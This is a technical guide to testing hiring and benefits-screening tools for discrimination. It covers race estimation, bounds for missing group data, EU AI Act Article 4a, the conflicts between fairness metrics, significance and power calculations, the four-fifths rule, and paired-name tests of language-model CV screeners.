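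This is probably because the errors depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the majority group in their ZIP code, so it mislabels many Black voters in mostly White areas. The voters it does label Black live disproportionately in areas with larger Black populations, where premiums in this data set were higher. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77. Premiums here depended heavily on ZIP code, so the distortion might be smaller for a tool that ignores addresses, but an assessor can't assume that the errors will widen a gap or that they will narrow it.

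The error from weighting is easier to predict. Suppose 50 Black and 50 White applicants all have names and addresses that give them a 0.5 probability of belonging to each group. The tool selects 10 of the Black applicants and 30 of the White ones, so the true impact ratio is 0.33. But because every applicant counts equally towards both groups, the weighted selection rate is 40% for each and the ratio is 1.00. Weighting detects differences in selection between people with different names and addresses, but misses differences between people whose names and addresses give the same probabilities.

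The loss can be large in real data. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) compared Black and White voters in North Carolina. The actual gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1. Their method, BIRDiE, produced an estimate of 48.5 from the same probabilities. It measures how outcomes vary by surname among people in the same area and attributes that variation to race.

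BIRDiE works only if surnames have no link to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That is more plausible for party registration than for hiring, where the name itself may affect the decision if a recruiter or CV tool reads it. McCartan and colleagues single out this kind of direct effect as breaking their assumption.

An employer that has self-reported race for some applicants can calculate the gap between racial groups among them twice, once from their answers and once from estimates of their race. If the results differ much, it shouldn't rely on estimates for the rest. Even if the results agree, applicants who reported their race may differ from those who didn't. Xin and colleagues recommend treating tests based on estimated race as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. In particular, a weighted ratio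 close to 1 is weak evidence that a tool treats groups alike.

Estimates of someone's race are also sensitive, even when they are wrong. LinkedIn's system never assigns a member to a single group. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the outcomes. The teams encrypt their data, match the records on scrambled member IDs, and decrypt only the totals for each group. LinkedIn then deletes the data on individual members.

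The system also changes some of the survey answers at random before using them, so that nobody can be sure what a given member said. With six categories, it keeps an answer unchanged with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), where ε is a privacy setting. At an ε of 2.7, an answer would have about a 75% chance of staying the same and about a 5% chance of changing to each of the other five categories. These privacy measures don't make the estimates more accurate, and Osoba and colleagues list calibrating BISG to LinkedIn's own members as future work.

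### Bounding the result when membership is missing

An assessor can calculate how far missing answers could move the result without guessing who belongs to which group. Suppose the tool selected s of a group's n known members, and another x applicants gave no answer. The group's selection rate could be as low as s/(n + x), if all x belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, or as high as (s + x)/(n + x), if all x belonged to it and the tool selected them all. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied these bounds to the audits that employers published under New York City's law.

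Suppose an employer selected 45 of the 100 applicants it knows are Black, and the top group's selection rate is 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 60 applicants left the question blank. If all 60 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 45/160, or 28%, if none of the 60 were selected, and as high as 105/160, or 66%, if all were. Dividing by the top group's 50% gives ratios of 0.56 and 1.31. The reported 0.90 is therefore compatible with either a serious gap against Black applicants or a gap in their favour. At the upper end, Black applicants would become the top group, and the previous top group would have a ratio of 0.76.

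These bounds are extreme because they require everyone who skipped the question to belong to one group and get the same result. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. The worst cases for different groups also can't all be true together, because the same 60 people can't belong to every group.

They had to work from published totals, but the employer knows how many of the 60 passed. The table shows how this and other assumptions narrow the range, with the top group's rate held at 50%.

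| Assumption about the 60 applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black, with any outcomes | 28% to 66% | 0.56 to 1.31 |
| 27 got through, and any of the 60 may be Black | 34% to 57% | 0.68 to 1.13 |
| 12 are Black, with any outcomes | 40% to 51% | 0.80 to 1.02 |
| 12 are Black, and 45% of them got through | 45% | 0.90 |

In the second row, the lowest rate occurs if all 33 rejected applicants are Black and the other 27 belong to a third group. The third row assumes that Black applicants make up 20% of both those who answered and those who didn't. In the New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme bounds. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed the same mix of groups among people with and without data, the figure fell to 28%.

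Which row to use depends on why the answers are missing. The last row is reasonable if the form failed to load for a random set of applicants. It isn't reasonable if Black applicants skip the question more often, or if applicants who skip it are selected less often than those who answer. The employer can check part of this by comparing selection rates for people who answered and people who didn't. A large difference is evidence against using the last row, but a small one doesn't prove that the groups skipped the question equally often.

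Similar reasoning works when outcomes and group membership are in separate data sets. If 90 of 100 applicants from one area passed and 40 are Black, at least 30 Black applicants must have passed, because the tool rejected only 10 people. Their selection rate is between 75% and 100%. But if only 50 applicants passed, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Beyond Internal Data* gives a method for finding every combination of outcomes and group membership that fits both data sets, and argues that useful estimates are possible even when the data sets' totals disagree.

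### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

In the EU, an employer that wants to ask applicants about their ethnicity, religion or disability needs an exception to data protection law, which in principle prohibits organisations from processing such "special categories" of data. Age and sex are not special categories. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally included an exception for detecting bias, but only for vendors of high-risk systems, so an employer using a recruitment tool could not rely on it.

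The July 2026 amendments replaced that provision with Article 4a. Vendors of high-risk systems keep their permission, and the article extends it to deployers of those systems and to vendors and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these newcomers, the processing must address biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must also show that the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet all of these conditions:

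- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation).
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
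- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The old Article 10(5), which Osborne Clarke reproduces alongside the new text, had almost identical conditions. The main change is who may use the exception.

Read literally, the ban on sharing stops an employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the vendor or an outside reviewer, so the test may have to run on the employer's own systems. An employer that lacks this data can't have software infer each applicant's race from a photograph, because Article 5 of the Act generally prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by race.

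In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators argue that deployers can cause bias themselves, and that systems outside the high-risk list can too, such as tools that score applications for public permits and licences. The employer that raised its cut-off to 75 points is an example of the first point, since the change created a gap that the vendor's tests would not have shown. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm summary, says the article may give companies a clearer route to test recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and healthcare triage.

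The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle. They accepted in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, from January 2026, that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias can harm many people. But they objected that the Commission's draft weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for vendors of high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. They also asked for examples, and wanted the extension limited to cases where the possible harm from bias in other systems was serious enough to justify using sensitive data.

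The final law restored "strictly necessary" for everyone and added the permit example. It also lists the kinds of harm that count but doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, so it only partly met that request.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still opposed the agreed text. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, it argues that the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of building and running AI, when its use should be exceptional. It also considers pseudonymisation weak protection, because advanced AI tools can re-identify the people in the data. It warns of an oversight gap for systems outside the high-risk list, which are exempt from most of the Act's requirements.

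The limits on access and the duty to delete reduce the risk of re-identification but don't remove it. EDRi's prediction that the use of sensitive data will become routine couldn't be tested when it wrote in June 2026, before the change took effect. The oversight objection is harder to answer, because Article 4a doesn't require organisations to tell a data protection authority when they start using the exception. They must record their reasons, and authorities can supervise them, but a regulator may learn of misuse only after a complaint or an inspection.

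## Choosing measures and telling a real gap from chance

Once the employer has outcomes and group membership in one table, it has to choose which measures to calculate. The impact ratio needs only a record of whom the tool selected. Other measures compare the tool's mistakes across groups, so they also need a record of what the right decision would have been.

### What each measure compares

The selection-rate gap is one group's selection rate minus the other's, while the impact ratio is one rate divided by the other. Rates of 50% and 40% have the same ratio as rates of 5% and 4%, but the first gap is ten percentage points and the second is one. Both measures suit decisions about who gets something people want, such as an interview, when nobody has a reliable record of who deserved it.

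*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) defends New York City's choice of the impact ratio on the grounds that an auditor can compute it for a live system without knowing the right answers. The paper also warns that equal ratios don't establish fairness. A tool that picked the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women would have a ratio of 1.00 but would turn away many of the strongest women.

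Error rates can catch that. For a tool that flags benefit claims as suspicious, the false positive rate is the share of honest claims it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of false claims it misses. The assessor should concentrate on the error that hurts the person the tool judges. For benefit claims that is usually the false positive, because an honest claimant then waits for the money. For a CV tool, where "positive" means a recommendation, it is the false negative, because the tool rejects a qualified applicant.

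Organisations often can't calculate these rates from their ordinary records. An agency that investigates only flagged claims never learns which false claims it missed, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job. The agency can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. The employer can interview a random sample of rejected applicants, although interviewers' ratings are a weaker standard than job performance and may themselves be biased.

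Calibration is about whether a score means the same thing in each group. If Y = 1 means that the predicted event happens and S is the score, a calibrated tool satisfies this for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

Virginia ODGA gives an example of a miscalibrated tool, where a 70% risk score corresponds to an actual risk of 50% in one group and 65% in the other. Calibration matters most when a person reads the score as a probability or a lender uses it to set an interest rate. If the organisation only acts on scores above a cut-off, the corresponding measure is predictive parity, which holds when the same share of flagged people in each group are true cases. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity if one group's scores cluster just above the cut-off while the other's are much higher.

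### Why a tool can't pass every measure

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 200 of group A's claims and 100 of group B's are false. The table shows the tool's results for group A and three ways it might perform on group B.

| | Group A | Group B, flags equally reliable | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 200 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
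| False claims among them | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 60 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 120 of 900 (13.3%) |
| False claims missed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

If flags are equally reliable in both groups, honest members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as honest members of group B. Equalising the error rates removes that gap, but 60% of flags in group B are then wrong, compared with 40% in group A. If the flag rates are equal instead, group B has less reliable flags and a higher false positive rate than group A.

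More careful engineering won't remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, and p is the group's true rate, here its share of false claims. The term p/(1 − p) is 0.25 for group A and 0.11 for group B. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, group A's FPR must be 2.25 times group B's.

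*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for true cases, and the same average score in both groups for everyone else. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of true cases.

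In a calibrated tool, each group's average score equals its true rate p. If true cases have an average score of x in both groups and everyone else has an average score of y, then px + (1 − p)y = p must hold for both groups. When the two values of p differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the true rates are nearly equal.

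Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equally predictive ratings had to produce unequal error rates.

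Virginia ODGA's guidebook contains the same conflict but doesn't mention it. In its made-up risk assessment, the tool rates 25% of group A and 40% of group B as high risk. Of the people rated high risk, 44% in group A and 46% in group B reoffend. The guidebook describes this as "over-prediction for Group B". By predictive parity, the groups barely differ, since a high-risk rating means nearly the same thing in both. But the other figures in the example imply false positive rates of about 17% for group A and 30% for group B, so people in group B who would not reoffend have grounds for complaint.

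An assessor should also question the true rates. If investigators check group A's claims more closely, they will find more false ones, and the tool will appear justified in flagging that group more often. Reoffending figures have the same weakness when they depend on arrests, because police don't patrol every neighbourhood equally.

### Fixing the measure and the threshold in advance

A vendor could advertise equal treatment on some measure with any version of group B's results in the table, so the assessor should choose both the measure and the scope before seeing any results. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that produce the most flattering figures.

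The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring vendors of high-risk systems to set their metrics and thresholds in advance, but a vendor could still choose ones it expects its system to pass. Deployers have more reason to care which kind of error affects their applicants or claimants, and they can specify their own metrics and thresholds in the purchase contract.

Virginia ODGA has agencies record which definition of fairness they chose and why. Its example thresholds are an impact ratio of at least 0.85 and differences of no more than five percentage points in false positive and false negative rates. The version of the benefits tool with equal error rates also meets the impact ratio threshold, since 80% of group A and 85% of group B avoid a flag, a ratio of 0.94. It passes all three even though its flags are much less reliable for group B, because none of the thresholds covers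 reliability. An agency that sends every flagged claimant a letter alleging fraud should probably add a threshold for how reliable flags are in each group.

The written plan should name the main measure, the favourable outcome, the comparison group, the cut-off, the threshold and the statistical test. The assessor can calculate other measures and should report them, but the pass or fail decision should rest on those in the plan.

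### Size and certainty

Even a tool that treats two groups alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would typically produce:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. If the underlying rates were equal, chance alone would produce a z that large about 5% of the time.

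Suppose the tool selects 200 of 400 men and 38 of 100 women. The combined rate is 238/500, or 0.476, which makes the denominator 0.0558. The gap is 0.12, so z is 0.12/0.0558, or 2.15. The table compares this result with two others.

| Selected | Impact ratio | z | Chance of a gap this large if the true rates are equal | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 men, 38 of 100 women | 0.76 | 2.15 | 3% | 0.58 to 0.99 |
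| 100 of 200 men, 19 of 50 women | 0.76 | 1.52 | 13% | 0.52 to 1.11 |
| 10,000 of 20,000 men, 9,600 of 20,000 women | 0.96 | 4.00 | Below 0.01% | 0.94 to 0.98 |

With 500 applicants, the gap is large and unlikely to be chance, so it meets the usual definition of adverse impact. With 250 applicants and the same selection rates, it no longer meets that definition. The tool is no better, but the employer has less evidence that the gap isn't chance. With 40,000 applicants, the gap is almost certainly real but small enough to pass the four-fifths rule easily.

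The ratio measures how big the gap is, and z measures how sure the assessor can be that the gap is real, so z alone can't show whether a gap is serious or harmless. Virginia ODGA's example thresholds blur this distinction by listing a non-significant result as a condition for passing, which makes it easier for organisations to pass if they test fewer people.

A 95% confidence interval shows both the size of the gap and how certain the estimate is. To calculate it for the ratio, the assessor first finds s = √[(1 − r₁)/(n₁r₁) + (1 − r₂)/(n₂r₂)], then divides the ratio by e^(1.96s) to get the lower limit and multiplies it by the same factor to get the upper limit. For the 500 applicants, s is 0.137 and the factor is 1.31, so the interval runs from 0.76/1.31 to 0.76 × 1.31, or from about 0.58 to just under 1. For the 250 applicants, the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.11. Because it includes 1,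 which would mean equal rates, the result is inconclusive.

A small ratio gap can still affect many people. If the tool with 40,000 applicants had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 400 more of them. That may justify looking for a cheap alternative.

### How many people a test needs

Before collecting data, the assessor can estimate whether the test has a fair chance of finding the gap that matters. That chance is the test's power, and 80% is a common target. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

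n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

To detect 50% against 40%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49/0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact version that matches the pooled z-test gives 388, so an employer should plan for about 390 people per group. With 100 per group, the minimum Virginia ODGA recommends, the test would detect this gap only about 29% of the time, but 100 per group is enough to detect 50% against 30%.

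Halving the gap between two groups' selection rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a gap between 50% and 45% takes about 1,560 people per group, and between 50% and 48% about 9,800. Testing a tool that selects few people also takes far more data for the same impact ratio. Rates of 5% and 4% have a ratio of 0.8, just like 50% and 40%, but detecting the gap between 5% and 4% takes about 6,700 people per group.

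Adding people to the larger group does little to make a test more precise. A test with 400 men and 100 women is about as precise as one with 160 of each, and adding men could never make it more precise than one with 200 of each. An employer with few female applicants has to combine comparable jobs or wait for more women to apply.

### Small groups

The z-test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when counts are small. Virginia ODGA recommends Fisher's exact test when any cell of the table has an expected count below five. The expected count is the number that would fall in the cell if both groups had the same rate.

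Suppose the tool selects 7 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. At equal rates, 4.5 of each would be selected, so Fisher's exact test applies. The test treats the total of 9 selections as fixed. There are 167,960 ways to select 9 of the 20 people. At most two women are selected in 5,860 of them, and at most two men in another 5,860. Together these are 7.0% of the total, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level. The z-test gives a z-score of 2.25 and a p-value of about 2.5%, which would have counted as significant.

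Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, note that courts accept both Fisher's test and the chi-square test and have to choose between them when they give different results. For two groups, the chi-square test is equivalent to the z-test. This is another reason to name the test in the plan. Fisher's test tends to be stricter, so an assessor who uses it will miss somewhat more real gaps.

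For very small groups, an interval is more informative than either test. In New York City's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women were selected, a rate of 41%. A Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small samples, runs from 22% to 64%. Dividing those limits by the white men's rate of 52.2% gives impact ratios from about 0.41 to 1.23. One more selection would have raised the reported ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The assessor can publish the ratio with its interval and keep adding cases, but can't conclude from it whether the tool is fair to this group.

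### Testing many jobs or groups

A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates are equal. Virginia ODGA makes a common mistake in explaining a p-value below 0.05 as "less than 5% chance the difference is due to random variation". The distinction matters most when an assessor runs many tests.

Suppose an employer tests 100 jobs, and the tool has a real gap in 10 of them. With 80% power, the tests find 8 of the real gaps. Another 4 or 5 jobs, 5% of the remaining 90, will look significant by chance. More than a third of the flagged jobs would then be false alarms, even though all have p-values below 0.05.

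The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The assessor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. Every result up to and including the last p-value that falls within its limit counts as significant. Here are the six smallest p-values from an employer with ten jobs. The other four are above 0.05.

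| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| Limit | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six jobs would be significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps the four with the smallest p-values. It keeps the job at 0.016, even though that p-value is above its own limit, because a job with a larger p-value is within its limit. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and would keep only the job at 0.001.

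The correction can change an assessor's conclusions considerably. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants in 6.1% of the positions they tested, but in only 0.8% after applying the correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also weakens the most striking figure in the City of New York's examples, the ratio of 0.58 for White applicants in the "culture fit" audit. The percentages imply that 15 of 40 White applicants and 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants scored above the median. Tested alone, that gap has a p-value of 0.03. But the audit compares six groups with the highest-scoring one, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. None of the six gaps meets that threshold. An employer with these results should collect more data before deciding that the tool disadvantages any group.

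The limits depend on the number of tests, so an employer could hide a real gap by adding dozens of comparisons that nobody had reason to worry about. The plan should therefore list which jobs and groups belong to the same set of tests.

### When the cut-off isn't the median

New York City's median-based measure for scoring tools in effect assumes that every employer advances the top half of its applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* how much this assumption can hide. All four worked at Holistic AI, a firm that performs these audits.

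In one of their examples, two groups have the same average score of 50, but group A's scores are bunched near the middle and group B's are spread out. The table uses standard deviations of 6 for group A and 14 for group B, and assumes normally distributed scores.

| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80, against B |
| 50 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
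| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20, against A |

An audit at the median would find the two groups equal. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 would select group B at five times the rate of group A, and one that only rejects people who score below 40 would disadvantage group B. The city's first draft of the rule compared average scores, which would also have missed both gaps.

Filippi and colleagues also looked at real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They tested ten models by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 combinations, and checked whether the four-fifths rule gave the same result at the median as at the company's cut-off. The results differed in four combinations. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

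Using the median hid a gap in three of the four cases, though in one of them the difference was tiny, with a ratio of 0.80 at the median and 0.79 at the real cut-off. In the fourth case it produced a false alarm, because the ratio for Asian candidates was just below 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off. The median figure was usually close enough here, but this company's cut-off was near the middle of the scores. Employers that advance only the top 5% or 10% have more reason to distrust the median figure.

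Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average is 0.83 and the share is 0.65. Both measures are useful to a vendor that doesn't know where its customers will set the cut-off, but they give weight to cut-offs that no employer would use. Filippi and colleagues agree that an assessor who knows the real cut-off should test the tool at that cut-off.

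Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic choice and recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores. An employer in New York City must still publish the median figure, but it can also report the ratio at its own cut-off and any others it is considering.

### Whether the four-fifths rule is worth keeping

The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though many people treat it as one. The EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Watkins and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company Parity, argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. They object in particular to fairness software that uses the rule to decide automatically whether a system discriminates.

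The rule also ignores sample size. If a tool has a true selection rate of 50% in each of two groups of 50 people, the ratio of the observed rates will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in four. With 500 people in each group, that almost never happens. A small employer with a fair tool can therefore fail the rule repeatedly, while a large platform with true rates of 50% and 48% will almost always pass.

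Another weakness of the impact ratio is that it depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If a fraud tool leaves 98% of one group and 96% of another unflagged, the ratio is 0.98. But the tool flags 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, which is twice the rate. When the unfavourable outcome is rare and serious, the assessor should compare its rates as well, because the favourable rates will almost always look equal.

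The result also depends on the comparison group. The original rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but Watkins and colleagues point out that a widely used definition in computer science uses the majority group instead. In one recruitment model that Filippi and colleagues tested, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.70 against Asian candidates, who had the highest rate. Against White candidates, the ratio would be 0.82, enough to pass. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of New York audits had at least one ratio above 1, which means that those auditors had not compared every group with the one that had the highest rate.

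Using the top group as the comparison has its own drawback, because a handful of people can set the rate that every other group is compared with. In New York City's "culture fit" example, the top group is four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom (75%) scored above the median. They make up 2.4% of the data, slightly too large a share for the auditor to leave out. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter. An assessor can avoid this by setting a minimum size for the comparison group in the plan.

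The rule still works as a screen, though these are good arguments against using it as a verdict. Anyone can calculate the ratio from two counts per group, without knowing who deserved to be selected, and can compare it across jobs and years. It also corrects a weakness of significance tests, which flag differences too small to matter when the data set is large enough. Virginia ODGA describes the rule as "a screening tool, not a safe harbor". The EEOC's planned repeal of the guidelines wouldn't affect these uses. According to the agency's summary, quoted in the National Law Review, it also wouldn't change how other agencies apply the guidelines.

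A sensible procedure is to calculate the ratio and its interval for every job and group in the plan. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap survives the correction for multiple tests, the employer should look for the cause. If the ratio is below 0.8 but the interval is wide, the employer should gather more cases and set a date to test again, so that a possible gap isn't left in place indefinitely. A clearly real gap deserves attention even when the ratio is above 0.8 if many people are affected or the decision is serious. Before closing any review, the employer should check that the groups are large enough for the test to detect a gap worth fixing.

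## Testing systems built on language models

Suppose the employer replaces its CV-scoring tool with a general language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Someone writes a prompt, instructions in ordinary English, that asks the model to compare each CV with the job advert and decide whether the applicant should get an interview. The employer can still compute impact ratios from its records. But rewording one sentence of the prompt, or an update from the model's supplier, can now change who gets an interview.

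### What to pin down before testing

A language model can answer with a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a paragraph of comments, and the format affects what a test can find. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tried six formats on four models, using 210 constructed CVs for 14 jobs in India. When they removed or added several qualifications, scores out of 100 changed most clearly and yes-or-no answers changed least. When a software engineer's CV lost three required qualifications, one model, MiniMax-M3, cut its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the CV every time. A model that accepts nearly everyone will also show almost no gap between groups.

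Language model scores have no built-in cut-off. Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated each model's "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others, so an employer that switches models but keeps its old cut-off may be changing its selection standard. Written comments have no cut-off either, so the assessor has to choose an outcome to count, such as whether the recruiter who read the comments offered an interview.

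If the model compares applicants side by side, their order matters too. All four models in that experiment picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite in five other models, where the candidate listed first of four gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. An assessor can't predict which position a new model will favor, so they should run each comparison in every order or in a random one.

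Suppliers also replace models on their own schedule. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research that found the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. The assessor should record the exact model version, the full prompt and the settings with every result, and retest when any of them changes.

### How to run a paired test

A paired test gives the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Researchers have long tested human recruiters the same way, by answering job adverts with matched fictitious applications.

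The assessor starts with CVs that carry no sign of identity. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, take this approach in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). They write neutral CVs in one step and add a single signal, such as sex, age or disability, in another, so that the second version is less likely to change the qualifications too. They also include CVs that don't fit the job, because a biased tool might promote an unqualified applicant as well as reject a qualified one. If a language model writes the CVs, it should come from a different family than the model under test, which might otherwise favour its own style.

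Next, the assessor adds the signal of group membership, such as a name. Each group needs several names, because names can also suggest social class. Vohra and Ravikiran put each of 40 names on each of 12 CVs, so that no group had stronger applications. In a side experiment with a smaller sample, the Black names were by chance on weaker applications, which produced an apparent effect of 0.32. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

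Testers then run the pairs through the deployed system with its real prompt, answer format and cut-off. Each CV needs a new session so that earlier CVs can't influence the answer. It also needs several runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Control pairs, in which one CV appears under two names from the same group, help testers estimate the noise. If swapping one man's name for another changes almost as many decisions as swapping a man's name for a woman's, most of the changes are noise.

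Suppose the employer tests 400 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

| | Woman's version recommended | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version recommended | 180 | 28 |
| Man's version rejected | 12 | 180 |

Only the 40 CVs with different results reveal anything about the gap. With b = 28 decisions that favour the man, c = 12 that favour the woman and n = 400 pairs, the gap and its standard error are:

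gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.1. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, divides b − c by √(b + c), which gives a z of 2.53. If names made no difference, chance would produce a z at least this far from zero about 1% of the time. The ordinary z-test, which treats the two versions as separate groups of people, would give only 1.13 for the same selection rates (52% and 48%) and would not find the gap significant. The impact ratio is 0.92, so the four-fifths rule wouldn't flag the gap either.

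Repeated runs make each CV's result more reliable but don't add new CVs. An assessor who runs each of 80 CVs five times should average the results for each CV first, then calculate the uncertainty from 80 differences, not 400. The same approach works for scores.

If a test finds no gap, the assessor still has to show that the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in some of their rankings of medical patients. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48. For a planted gap of 0.10, the estimate was 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the test couldn't distinguish a gap that small from none.

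### What a paired test misses

Because the two CVs are otherwise identical, a reliable gap shows that the name changed the decision. Historical data rarely give such clear evidence of cause. But a tool that marks down career breaks will mark down both versions of a CV equally, so the paired test will find no gap, even if fewer women get interviews because more of them have taken breaks. The test also cannot measure how many real applicants lost out, since that depends on who applies and what recruiters do with the model's advice, so the employer needs its own selection rates as well.

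Groups can also differ in what they write about themselves. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models 620 de-identified CVs that all listed English as the only language. The CVs varied only in a section on community work, activities and interests. When asked to identify the writer's background, the models named the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but when the clues were faint their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. So removing names doesn't hide an applicant's background, and a test that swaps only names covers just one of the ways a model can detect it.

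A model can detect someone's background without using it. When the models scored these CVs for a job, any general difference between the minority groups and the Anglo group was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of the models also shortlisted every CV, so their shortlists couldn't reveal any difference between groups.

A badly designed test can create an apparent gap between groups. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two CVs, the results implied a selection ratio of 0.39 against the Anglo group, which would look like severe adverse impact. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the apparent gap disappeared. An assessor should allow ties unless the deployed system does not allow them.

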